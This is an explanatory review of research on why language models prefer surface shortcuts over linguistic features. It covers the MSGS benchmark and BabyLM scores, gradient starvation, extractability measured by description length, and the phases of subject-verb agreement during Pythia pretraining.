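Suppose that a test has ten sentences, five with the main verb in "-ing" and five without. A model marks one of the first five as 1 and three of the other five as 1. So *TP* = 1, *FN* = 4, *FP* = 3 and *TN* = 2, and

LBS = (1 × 2 − 3 × 4) / √(4 × 5 × 5 × 6) = −10 / 24.5 = −0.41.

Scores range from −1, for a model that always follows the surface rule, to 1, for one that always follows the linguistic rule. The model's score of −0.41 means that it leans towards the surface rule.

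When a model makes the same number of errors on each label, the formula reduces to 2 × accuracy − 1, so a score of −0.5 corresponds to 25% accuracy. A score of 0 is harder to interpret because a model gets about 0 whether it guesses or follows each rule half of the time. An average over several runs can also be 0 because half scored 1 and half scored −1.

### Can the model learn the feature at all?

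A model that cannot recognize a control construction has to use the surface rule, so its use of that rule is not evidence of a preference. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which the labels fit only that feature. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task at a given learning rate (the size of the weight updates), they discarded its results at that learning rate for every task with that feature.

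Warstadt et al. pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, and kept three models for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on every task at three learning rates, for 3,471 runs in total.

Most models scored close to 1 on most control tasks. The exceptions were the tasks for syntactic category and syntactic construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. So 100 million words were enough for models to do well on the control tasks for all four linguistic features, and far fewer were enough for the two features that concern verb forms.

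This result partly reflects how the researchers chose the features. They dropped several that their models could not learn, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the public RoBERTa-base could recognize. The finding that models need little text therefore applies to fairly easy linguistic features. The control tasks also involve fine-tuning, so they show that a model can learn a feature from labelled examples, not how easily a classifier can read it from the pretrained model (its extractability).

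### Preference comes later

When the training labels fit both rules, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa-base favored the linguistic rules overall, and it still followed the surface rule in many runs.

Most of these models had passed the control tasks, so they could learn the linguistic feature but did not use it when a surface feature worked just as well. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that learning to represent a feature is separate from learning to prefer it, and that the second takes most of the pretraining text. Models pretrained on 100 million words could learn all four linguistic features, but a general preference for them appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

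To measure preference more finely, the researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that follow the linguistic rule and break the surface rule. They call this inoculation, after the work of Liu, Schwartz and Smith. If two models both follow the surface rule without these sentences, the one that switches to the linguistic rule with fewer of them has the weaker surface preference.

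The table also gives each group's perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts hidden words. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Pretraining text | Perplexity | Without inoculation | Where the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 134–153 | surface | does not fully overtake it, even at 1% |
| 10 million | 10.8–11.6 | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
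| 100 million | 4.6–5.0 | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | 3.8–4.3 | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | not comparable | mixed, leaning linguistic | already under way at 0% |

The models trained on 10 million and 100 million words switch in the same range, although their perplexities differ by a factor of more than two. The preference does not seem to change at a steady rate as models get better at predicting words.

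The task that pairs irregular verbs with title case is a typical example. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the surface rule but never used the linguistic one. Those pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words used the linguistic rule reliably only when 1% of the training sentences ruled out the surface rule, whereas the public model needed ten such sentences.

Counterexamples are much less effective in MNLI. BERT mostly follows the lexical-overlap heuristic there, even though about 11% of the pairs to which the heuristic applies contradict it. Warstadt and colleagues note that NLI requires a combination of grammar, meaning and world knowledge, and they expect models to need more data to represent and prefer such complex features than the simple ones in MSGS.

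The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words is weakened by having only one model trained on 30 billion, whose pretraining text includes news and web pages that the smaller sets lack. The models trained on 1 million words are also smaller than the rest, with 45 million parameters (adjustable weights) instead of 125 million. The results are consistent with the idea that a model starts with surface preferences and loses them later, but they do not show this happening in any single model, because separate models were trained on each amount of text.

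### Which surface rules win

Warstadt and colleagues report that the models strongly favored title case over the linguistic features, and favored lexical content and word order over them less strongly. Most models followed the linguistic rule rather than length, even without inoculation. On tasks with lexical content, the public RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed the linguistic rule. It used properties such as the form of the main verb, although checking for "the" would also have solved these tasks.

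They present the scores for individual features only as plots. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) give averages for BERT and for models they pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model 20 times on each task, with five random seeds and four learning rates. The upper part of the table averages over the linguistic features, and the lower part over the surface features.

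| Feature | BERT | 98 million parameters | 9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | | | |
| Absolute position | −0.55 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Title case | −0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Lexical content | 0.28 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Relative position | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Length | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| **Linguistic** | | | |
| Morphology | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Syntactic category | −0.17 | −0.46 | −0.69 |
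| Syntactic position | −0.19 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Syntactic construction | −0.36 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

The two models with little pretraining text almost always follow the absolute-position heuristic. BERT, whose pretraining text has over 3 billion words, also prefers it, but less consistently. Its score of −0.55 corresponds to about 22% accuracy if the errors are evenly divided between the labels. BERT shows a stronger preference only for title case.

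A model's score depends more on the surface feature being tested than on the linguistic feature it competes with. BERT's scores range from −0.95 to 0.66 across the surface features, but only from −0.36 to 0.31 across the linguistic ones. A general statement that a model "prefers surface features" therefore depends heavily on which features the test includes. If MSGS had five versions of the length feature, BERT would appear to strongly prefer linguistic features.

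Samuel and colleagues describe length as the hardest surface feature to detect. A model has to compare the number of words with a threshold, whereas title case affects most words in the sentence and absolute position depends only on the first. This may explain why models so often follow the linguistic rule instead of length, but not why BERT usually follows that rule instead of lexical content, which requires only finding "the" anywhere in the sentence.

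### A test of pretraining with retrieval

Samuel and colleagues used MSGS to study retrieval, in which a model has access to relevant documents while it predicts hidden words. They thought such a model would need to store fewer facts and could use more of its capacity for syntax. To control the quality of the documents, they gave the model a paraphrase of each passage. After pretraining, they removed the connection to the paraphrases and tested the language model alone.

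In the models with 98 million parameters, retrieval raised the average LBS from −0.47 to −0.37, a small shift toward syntax. Because removing the connection damages a model, the researchers had put a simple layer, or "patch", in its place. When they added the same patch to the model without retrieval, which did not need it, that model's average rose to −0.40, leaving a difference of only 0.03. They attribute the patch's unexpected effect to the high variation in MSGS scores. Retrieval did not weaken the absolute-position heuristic, since the score went from −0.95 to −1.00. The researchers have better evidence that retrieval improves syntax from other tests, such as how well a simple classifier could recover the grammatical links between words.

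### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child hears. Its main limit is 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 competition. The organizers released MSGS only two weeks before the deadline so that teams could not tailor their models to it.

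The competition used a reduced version of MSGS. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), it kept three linguistic features (all except morphology) and two surface features (lexical content and relative position), so it did not test absolute position. This left five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. The next table gives the average LBS on the six ambiguous tasks and the range across them. For comparison, the organizers also ran the public RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta.

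| Model | Pretraining text | Average | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | trillions of words | −0.24 | −0.96 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion | −0.37 | −0.95 | 0.46 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million | 0.24 | −0.35 | 0.88 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 0.10 | −0.53 | 0.97 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | −0.01 | −0.71 | 0.95 |
| OPT, a baseline | 100 million | −0.39 | −0.99 | 0.35 |

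Most entries had negative averages. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) takes this as a sign that models can hardly acquire a linguistic preference from less than 100 million words. That reading is doubtful because the two larger models, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of times more text, also have negative averages, while Contextualizer and ELC-BERT reached positive ones with 100 million words.

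Both entries trained for a long time on their small corpora. ELC-BERT, in which each layer receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, made more than 450 passes through the data. Contextualizer recombined its text 40 times to produce as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. The amount of training may therefore matter as well as the amount of text. However, the competition did not test the two separately, and both entries had other unusual features.

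RoBERTa-base had an MSGS score of 0.24 on the leaderboard, but −0.37 on the ambiguous tasks alone. The leaderboard score averages all subtasks and apparently includes the control tasks, where a high score shows only that the model can learn the feature. If so, RoBERTa-base averaged about 0.97 on the controls. *Mini Minds* (2023), which describes two small entries, reports a similar gap, with scores above 0.9 on most control tasks and lower scores on the ambiguous ones. MSGS was built to distinguish whether a model represents a feature from whether it prefers that feature, and an average over both kinds of task combines the two.

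MSGS was only briefly part of the BabyLM competition. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) no longer lists it among the evaluation tasks, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives official tasks for 2026 that include MNLI but not MSGS.

### Sensitivity to fine-tuning

RoBERTa-base's low BabyLM score is surprising because the same public model leaned towards the linguistic rules in 2020. It scored −0.95 on the task that pairs the main verb with lexical content, although it usually favoured the linguistic rule on lexical-content tasks in the original study. The BabyLM organizers removed sentences with words that were rare in the BabyLM text and used their own fine-tuning settings. Chance may also have contributed, since the 2020 result for each task comes from only three runs of this model, one per learning rate.

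Scores vary widely between fine-tuning runs of the same model. In *Not all layers are equally as important*, Charpentier and Samuel (2023) fine-tuned their ELC-BERT several times and found an average LBS of −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas the official result for the 100-million-word model was 0.10. The model they had built it from averaged −0.42. A significance test on all the scores favoured ELC-BERT, but comparing a single run of each model could easily have reversed the order.

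The 100 copies of BERT also varied widely on HANS, and MSGS leaves even more room for such variation because its ambiguous training sets contain nothing that favours either rule. BabyLM participants could change the fine-tuning settings, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Artificial sentences and narrow features

The templates produce grammatical but often implausible sentences, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this should not matter, because none of the nine features depends on plausibility. The argument is sound for a model that has learned the feature. But a model might choose differently between a surface rule and a linguistic one in ordinary text, where the two kinds of features rarely match perfectly across thousands of examples.

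Each feature covers only a small part of the category it represents. The morphology feature, for example, only distinguishes irregular past-tense verbs like "slept" from plural present-tense verbs like "meow". The researchers left out regular past-tense verbs because a model could recognize them by the letters at the end. They caution that MSGS covers too few features to show which kinds of linguistic knowledge RoBERTa prefers. The surface features also differ in how simple they are for RoBERTa, because it receives text as word pieces rather than whole words or letters.

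## Why the easier feature is learned first

Most models in the MSGS experiments could also learn the linguistic features, so inability alone cannot explain why models use shortcuts. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights to reduce the loss, also helps explain it. A model with only two weights can reproduce the order in which BERT learned MNLI, with the shortcut first and the exceptions much later.

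### Two features and two weights

Suppose that every example has a label, +1 or −1, and two features. The easy feature has size 1, and its sign matches the label on 95% of examples. The hard feature has size 0.2, and its sign always matches. A logistic model multiplies the features by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. The margin *m* is this sum times the label, so the model is right when *m* is positive:

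ordinary example: *m* = *w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂

counterexample: *m* = −*w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂.

The model gives the correct label a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), and training minimizes the average of −ln *p*. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, the probability of the wrong label. Write *p*ₒ for ordinary examples and *p*꜀ for counterexamples. With a learning rate of 1, each step changes the weights by

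Δ*w*₁ = 0.95(1 − *p*ₒ) − 0.05(1 − *p*꜀)

Δ*w*₂ = 0.2 × [0.95(1 − *p*ₒ) + 0.05(1 − *p*꜀)].

Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 0.5. The first step raises *w*₁ to 0.45 and *w*₂ to 0.10, which changes the margin of the counterexamples by −0.45 + 0.02 = −0.43, so the model is now wrong on every counterexample. This change is half of 0.04 − 0.90, where 0.90 is the share of examples on which the easy feature matches the label minus the share on which it does not, and 0.04 is the square of the hard feature's size. The size is squared because it scales both the update to the feature's weight and the effect of that weight on the margin.

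The table follows the same calculation further.

| Step | *w*₁ (easy) | *w*₂ (hard) | *p*, ordinary examples | *p*, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 62% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.53 | 88% | 14% |
| 60 | 2.67 | 1.6 | 95% | 9% |
| 300 | 2.15 | 5.5 | 96% | 26% |
| 600 | 1.82 | 9.1 | 97% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 12.2 | 98% | 69% |

By about step 60, the model fits the ordinary examples so well that each one contributes little to the gradient. The counterexamples are 5% of the data, but their total contribution is now as large as that of the other 95%. The two contributions cancel out for the easy feature, so *w*₁ stops growing, but they add together for the hard feature, so *w*₂ keeps growing. Accuracy still stays at 95% until around step 600, when 0.2*w*₂ overtakes *w*₁ and the model gets every example right.

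The delay is longer when there are fewer counterexamples. If they make up 1% of the data instead of 5%, the model needs roughly 4,000 steps to get them right.

If the training data contains no counterexamples, the order never reverses. Both weights grow in a fixed proportion, *w*₂ = 0.2*w*₁, so the margin on any counterexample at test time is −*w*₁ + 0.04*w*₁ = −0.96*w*₁. This margin is negative from the first step, and further training makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

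*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses a similar linear classifier and finds the same early step, which changes the unreliable feature's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of examples on which that feature matches the label (0.90 here). It also shows that the ratio of that weight to the reliable feature's weight can shrink as slowly as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. The same happens in the two-weight model, where *w*₁ settles at about 1.47 while *w*₂ grows with the logarithm of time.

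In the model, the hard feature is present from the start, but in practice a network may have to build it. The model also cannot memorize individual examples, whereas a large network can memorize the counterexamples and may reach zero loss on them without learning the hard feature.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-weight model, learning the easy feature slows learning of the hard one because it removes the errors that would have trained it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with two perfectly reliable features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only a share *λ* of them. They proved that, when training stops, the network's log-odds for an example with only the rarer feature are at most *λ* times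 its log-odds for one with only the common feature. If the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only the common feature, its confidence on examples with only the rarer one is at most 72% when *λ* is 0.1 and at most 52% when *λ* is 0.01.

They also trained a network to tell dogs from cats in photographs, after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. The network correctly labelled 100% of new images altered the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. As in the two-weight model, nothing corrected the brightness rule because the training set had no counterexamples to it.

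*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified setting, a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights. In a small experiment with a 500-unit network, shifting the data points slightly made two classes separable along one axis, and the network then did not use the other axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

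Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data, because ignoring weaker features keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns. It is harmful only when the dominant feature fails on later data, and the training data alone may not show whether it will.

### Measuring extractability in advance

The size of a feature is known in the two-weight model, but nobody can directly measure the size of "the verb agrees with its subject" in BERT. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how easily a model learns each feature on its own, and tested whether this predicts which feature the model uses when two compete.

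Their measure of extractability is the minimum description length, or MDL. The researchers divide labelled examples into blocks, train a classifier on the blocks so far and use it to predict the labels in the next block. The description length is the total cost of these predictions in bits:

MDL = sum over examples of −log₂(probability of the correct label, from a classifier trained on earlier blocks).

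A prediction made with 50% confidence adds 1 bit to the description length, and a correct prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.15 bits. A low total therefore means that the classifier became accurate after few examples. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) uses description length to study other networks and points out that it combines final accuracy with speed of learning.

Lovering and colleagues compare a target feature, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature, which often accompanies it. They define relative extractability as MDL(spurious)/MDL(target), so a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn. They measure the evidence against the spurious feature as the share of training examples that have it without the target. These examples are the counterexamples described in earlier sections.

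They began with an LSTM and artificial sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2.

| Target feature | MDL of target, thousand bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.002 |
| It has a repeated number anywhere | 242 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers are the same | 398 | 0.001 |

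The LSTM made no errors in detecting the presence of a 1 once counterexamples reached 0.1% of the training data, but it failed to learn whether the first and last numbers matched even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

### Agreement and other grammatical features

The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The target feature was a rule about subject-verb agreement, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, or gaps such as the missing object in "I know what you recognized". They paired each rule with shallow features that the models could learn instead, which gave 20 combinations, seven of them for agreement.

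One shallow feature for agreement was the nearest-noun rule. In the initial training sentences, the verb agreed either with both its subject and the nearest noun or with neither. The researchers then added counterexamples labeled ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet is", in which the verb agrees only with the nearest noun.

Each training set started with 2,000 sentences. For each combination, the researchers tried counterexample shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds. They recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. If the hypothesis is right, this share should fall as the relative extractability of the target rises.

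The first two columns of the table show the correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples each model needed. They use two measures of extractability, description length and the area under the loss curve. The last column, taken from an online summary by Lovering and colleagues, shows the correlation between relative extractability and average F-score. All the values are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

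| Model | Evidence needed (description length) | Evidence needed (loss curve) | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with fixed word vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The prediction holds for all four pretrained transformers. When the target feature was easier to learn than the spurious one, models often used the target feature even without counterexamples. The result for the LSTM depends on the measure, partly because the LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even in isolation. BERT and T5 learned all 20 in isolation, so their failures with few counterexamples were not due to an inability to learn the target features.

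These correlations are less precise than they look. If the 20 combinations were independent, the 95% range for BERT's −0.82 would be about −0.6 to −0.9, and the range for GPT-2's −0.50 would be from almost zero to about −0.8. But the combinations share templates, so they are not fully independent.

The ease of the spurious feature seems to matter more than the difficulty of the target. With the loss-curve measure, the spurious feature's score alone correlates at −0.62 for BERT and −0.72 for RoBERTa, nearly the same as the ratio's correlations. The target's score alone correlates at 0.47 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

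The test also contains no sentences with the target feature alone. For the nearest-noun rule, those would be sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", the usual test for attraction errors. A model that requires the verb to agree with both nouns would therefore pass without having learned the intended rule.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for its output (a reward) instead of a correct answer to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability also predicts what a model learns from rewards. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and added markers that carried a target feature, a spurious feature, both or neither. GPT-2 received a high reward for continuing with positive text when the target was present and with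 negative text when it was absent.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film" instead of "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$", placed after any "#" | "#" | 1.33 | none |
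| "$", placed before any "#" | "#" | 1.58 | none |
| Begins with "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The last column gives the share of counterexamples in training at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. The order fits the hypothesis exactly, although there are only six tasks and the ratios 0.57 and 0.65 are too close to rank with confidence. The first and last rows are the most informative because they use the same two features with the roles swapped, and the required share of counterexamples changes from 50% to none.

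Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with only the target feature, which Lovering and colleagues had left out of their language experiments. More counterexamples helped on these prompts in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks with hard targets. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt instead of the target rule. In the task about even numbers of spaces, training with many counterexamples also led GPT-2 to write negative text even when both features were present, possibly because so few training prompts still called for positive text.

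The researchers left out runs in which GPT-2 failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that had otherwise worked.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples in which the features predicted different labels. The davinci version had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions.

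The next table shows the percentage of MNLI pairs on which each model followed the competing feature instead of entailment. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3 | 27.3 |
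| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Davinci followed word overlap more often than entailment, while text-davinci-002 preferred entailment in every comparison. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks. Davinci may also have been unable to judge entailment, since smaller models often do no better than chance on NLI from prompts.

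Counterexamples in the prompt had a moderate effect. When the researchers replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only each dataset's standard label, the share of answers that followed that label rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002, averaged over NLI, question answering and toxicity classification. They infer that in-context learning may partly consist of recognizing a familiar task rather than learning a new rule from the examples. They also note that extractability, as Lovering and colleagues define it, is hard to apply to prompts.

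### Simplicity bias as compression

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) formalizes this tendency using description length. A learner that minimizes description length selects the rule with the smallest total number of bits, counting those needed to describe the rule and those needed to correct its errors.

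The amount of data can change which rule is preferred. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut but makes no errors, while the shortcut is wrong on 5% of examples. Encoding each label then takes about 0.29 bits under the shortcut, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after 1,000/0.29, or about 3,500, examples. Without counterexamples, the shortcut has no errors to correct and gives the shorter description however much data there is.

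*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* derives such a shift in preference as the amount of data grows. It reports that the theory accurately predicts how trained networks behave on partly artificial datasets when the shortcut fails. The theory concerns the number of different examples, whereas gradient starvation concerns the number of training steps.

### What makes a feature easy

To make a testable prediction from simplicity bias, researchers have to measure how easy each feature is before the two compete. If "simple" just means "learned first", simplicity bias explains nothing, because it would be true of any order. Intuition is also unreliable, since counting the words in a sentence looks trivial to a person, but models on MSGS seldom used length.

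Lovering and colleagues do this by measuring each feature in a separate training run. But their measure also depends on learning speed, and they compute it by training the whole model rather than examining a fixed representation. They show that a model tends to use features it learns quickly in isolation over others, but they don't explain why it learns those features quickly. They say they have not established a causal link. One could test for a link by making a feature easier to extract through extra training, then checking whether the model uses it more.

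Another possible measure, which does not require training the whole model, is how accurately a linear classifier can read a feature from the untrained network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in which image models given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that the classifier could read more accurately. In some cases, the models relied on a less predictive feature because it had a linear relationship to the labels. However, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes extensive criticism of using such classifiers to determine how much linguistic information a representation contains.

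How easily a feature is learned also depends on the network and its data. Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer on the same four target features as the LSTM. For the feature that the first and last numbers match, relative extractability was 0.29 in the transformer and 0.001 in the LSTM. Part of the difference may come from vocabulary size, which was 10 symbols in one study and 50,000 in the other.

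Pretraining can reverse the order. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) summarized earlier work on turning statements into questions. In that work, models trained from scratch on ambiguous examples usually adopted the surface rule, while pretrained models usually adopted the linguistic one. He noted that this comparison is confounded because pretraining text contains some direct evidence for the linguistic rule.

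*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proposes an explanation for the effect of pretraining. When training hides a word that would serve as a shortcut, the model has to predict that word from its context, which includes more reliable features. Its representation of the shortcut then carries information about those features, so when the model later relies on the shortcut, it also relies partly on them. The argument does not depend on knowing which words are shortcuts.

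### Learned first, but not always kept

The order of learning does not determine which rule a model ends up using. With 5% counterexamples, the two-weight model uses the easy feature first and eventually gets every example right, but without counterexamples its answers always follow the easy feature. The early steps look much the same in both cases, so how quickly the model learns the shortcut does not show which rule it will end up using. Tu and colleagues also found that BERT's lexical-overlap scores kept improving after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

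The easy feature may also be worth keeping. Joshi and colleagues distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it. Word overlap is of the second kind. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher" removes both some of the overlap and the entailment. Even a perfect reader has to notice which words the sentences share. For NLI, learning overlap first may therefore be a step towards the intended rule, provided that the model then learns how word order and grammar change the answer.

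## Agreement over the course of pretraining

In the two-weight model, the easy feature determines the answers at first, and the reliable one does later. If the nearest noun is the easy feature for agreement, a language model should make verbs agree with it early in pretraining and with the subject later. Tests of checkpoints have found this order, with models using an even simpler rule before either.

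### Three phases in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of transformer language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Michaelov and Arnett used ten training runs for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs for a given size differ in their random initial weights and the order of the training text.

The test gave each checkpoint the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the verb. Some beginnings had one noun ("The athlete"), and others had a second noun in a prepositional phrase ("The athlete near the bikes"). Each noun could be singular or plural, so there were six conditions.

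For "is" and "are", the models go through three phases. At first they almost always give "is" the higher probability, so they are correct for singular subjects and wrong for plural ones. Around steps 128 to 512, accuracy rises sharply on plural subjects that stand alone or come before another plural noun. In the same period, it falls sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor, as in "The athlete near the bikes", and stays low on plural subjects followed by a singular attractor. After that, accuracy improves in all conditions until the end of training. One Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the second phase falls roughly between 250 million and 1 billion tokens.

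The next table shows what a model would score if it followed one rule perfectly in each phase. The real models change more gradually.

| Sentence up to the verb | More frequent form ("is") | Preceding noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | right | right | right |
| The athletes | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong | right |
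| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right | right |
| **Average, all six** | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| **Average, last four** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two rules give the same average over the four conditions with a second noun, so that average doesn't show when a model switches from one rule to the other. In the real models, the average over all conditions barely improves before steps 256 to 512, and sometimes falls. It then rises, slowly in the smaller models and faster in the larger ones.

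The pattern reverses for verbs other than "be". Their plural form is more common because it is also used after "to", as in "to know". The Pythia training text contains "know" 131 million times and "knows" 11 million times, whereas "is" outnumbers "are" by 2.06 billion to 816 million. The models therefore start out biased toward "know", and in the second phase their accuracy falls on "The athletes near the bike" instead of "The athlete near the bikes". A general bias toward singular or plural verbs could not produce both patterns.

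The strength of the early preference depends only partly on how much more frequent one form of the verb is than the other. "Stimulate" is 2.2 times as frequent as "stimulates", the smallest ratio among the 15 verbs other than "be", and the models' preference for it is much weaker than for the other plural forms. But "is" is only 2.5 times as frequent as "are", and the preference for "is" is almost total. Individual verbs also depart from the pattern in other ways, such as "observe", for which the preference seems to reverse briefly at step 512 in some models.

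### One-word, two-word and longer statistics

The first two phases resemble the predictions of very simple language models. An *n*-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it by counting how often they occurred together in a body of text. A one-word, or unigram, model ignores the context and uses only the frequency of each word. A two-word, or bigram, model uses the preceding word:

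P(are | bikes) = count of "bikes are" / count of "bikes".

Pythia behaves like a unigram model in the first phase, always preferring "is" to "are", and like a bigram model in the second, preferring the verb that matches the preceding noun. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the phases may reflect a general tendency of transformers to resemble unigram, then bigram, then trigram (three-word) models during training.

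The tendency is well documented. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters each, saving 222 checkpoints from each run. At every checkpoint they measured the surprisal of a million tokens of new text. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so it is low when the model predicts well. The models' surprisals were most like those of a unigram model at about step 1,000, after 33 million tokens, and then most like those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

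The models' generated text changed in a similar way. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first".

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in the Pythia models themselves, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in small models of two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV. As a model became more like the longer *n*-gram models, it became less like the shorter ones, and this decline was greater in larger models. The larger Pythia models also improve faster and more completely on agreement, as one would expect if they move further from short-range statistics.

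The phases do not come at a fixed point in training, whether measured in tokens or steps. The models in the study by Chang and colleagues were most like a unigram model after 33 million tokens, at step 1,000. The Pythia models still choose between "is" and "are" mainly by frequency after about 250 million tokens, at step 128. Michaelov and colleagues also found that the number of tokens explained the timing no better than the number of steps. The step ranges for Pythia therefore cannot be carried over to other models.

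The case for a unigram phase in agreement is strong, because the model's early preferences, "is" over "are" but "know" over "knows", match the word counts. The case for a strict bigram phase is weaker. Michaelov and Arnett did not compute a bigram model's answers on their sentences, many of which contain word pairs that must be very rare, such as "bike knows". When a pair has no counts, an *n*-gram model normally falls back on the frequency of the verb alone, which would favour "know". If the singular attractor "bike" still shifts the model towards "knows", the model has probably learned something about singular nouns in general. It would then be using a short context, as a bigram model does, but with categories of words instead of particular pairs.

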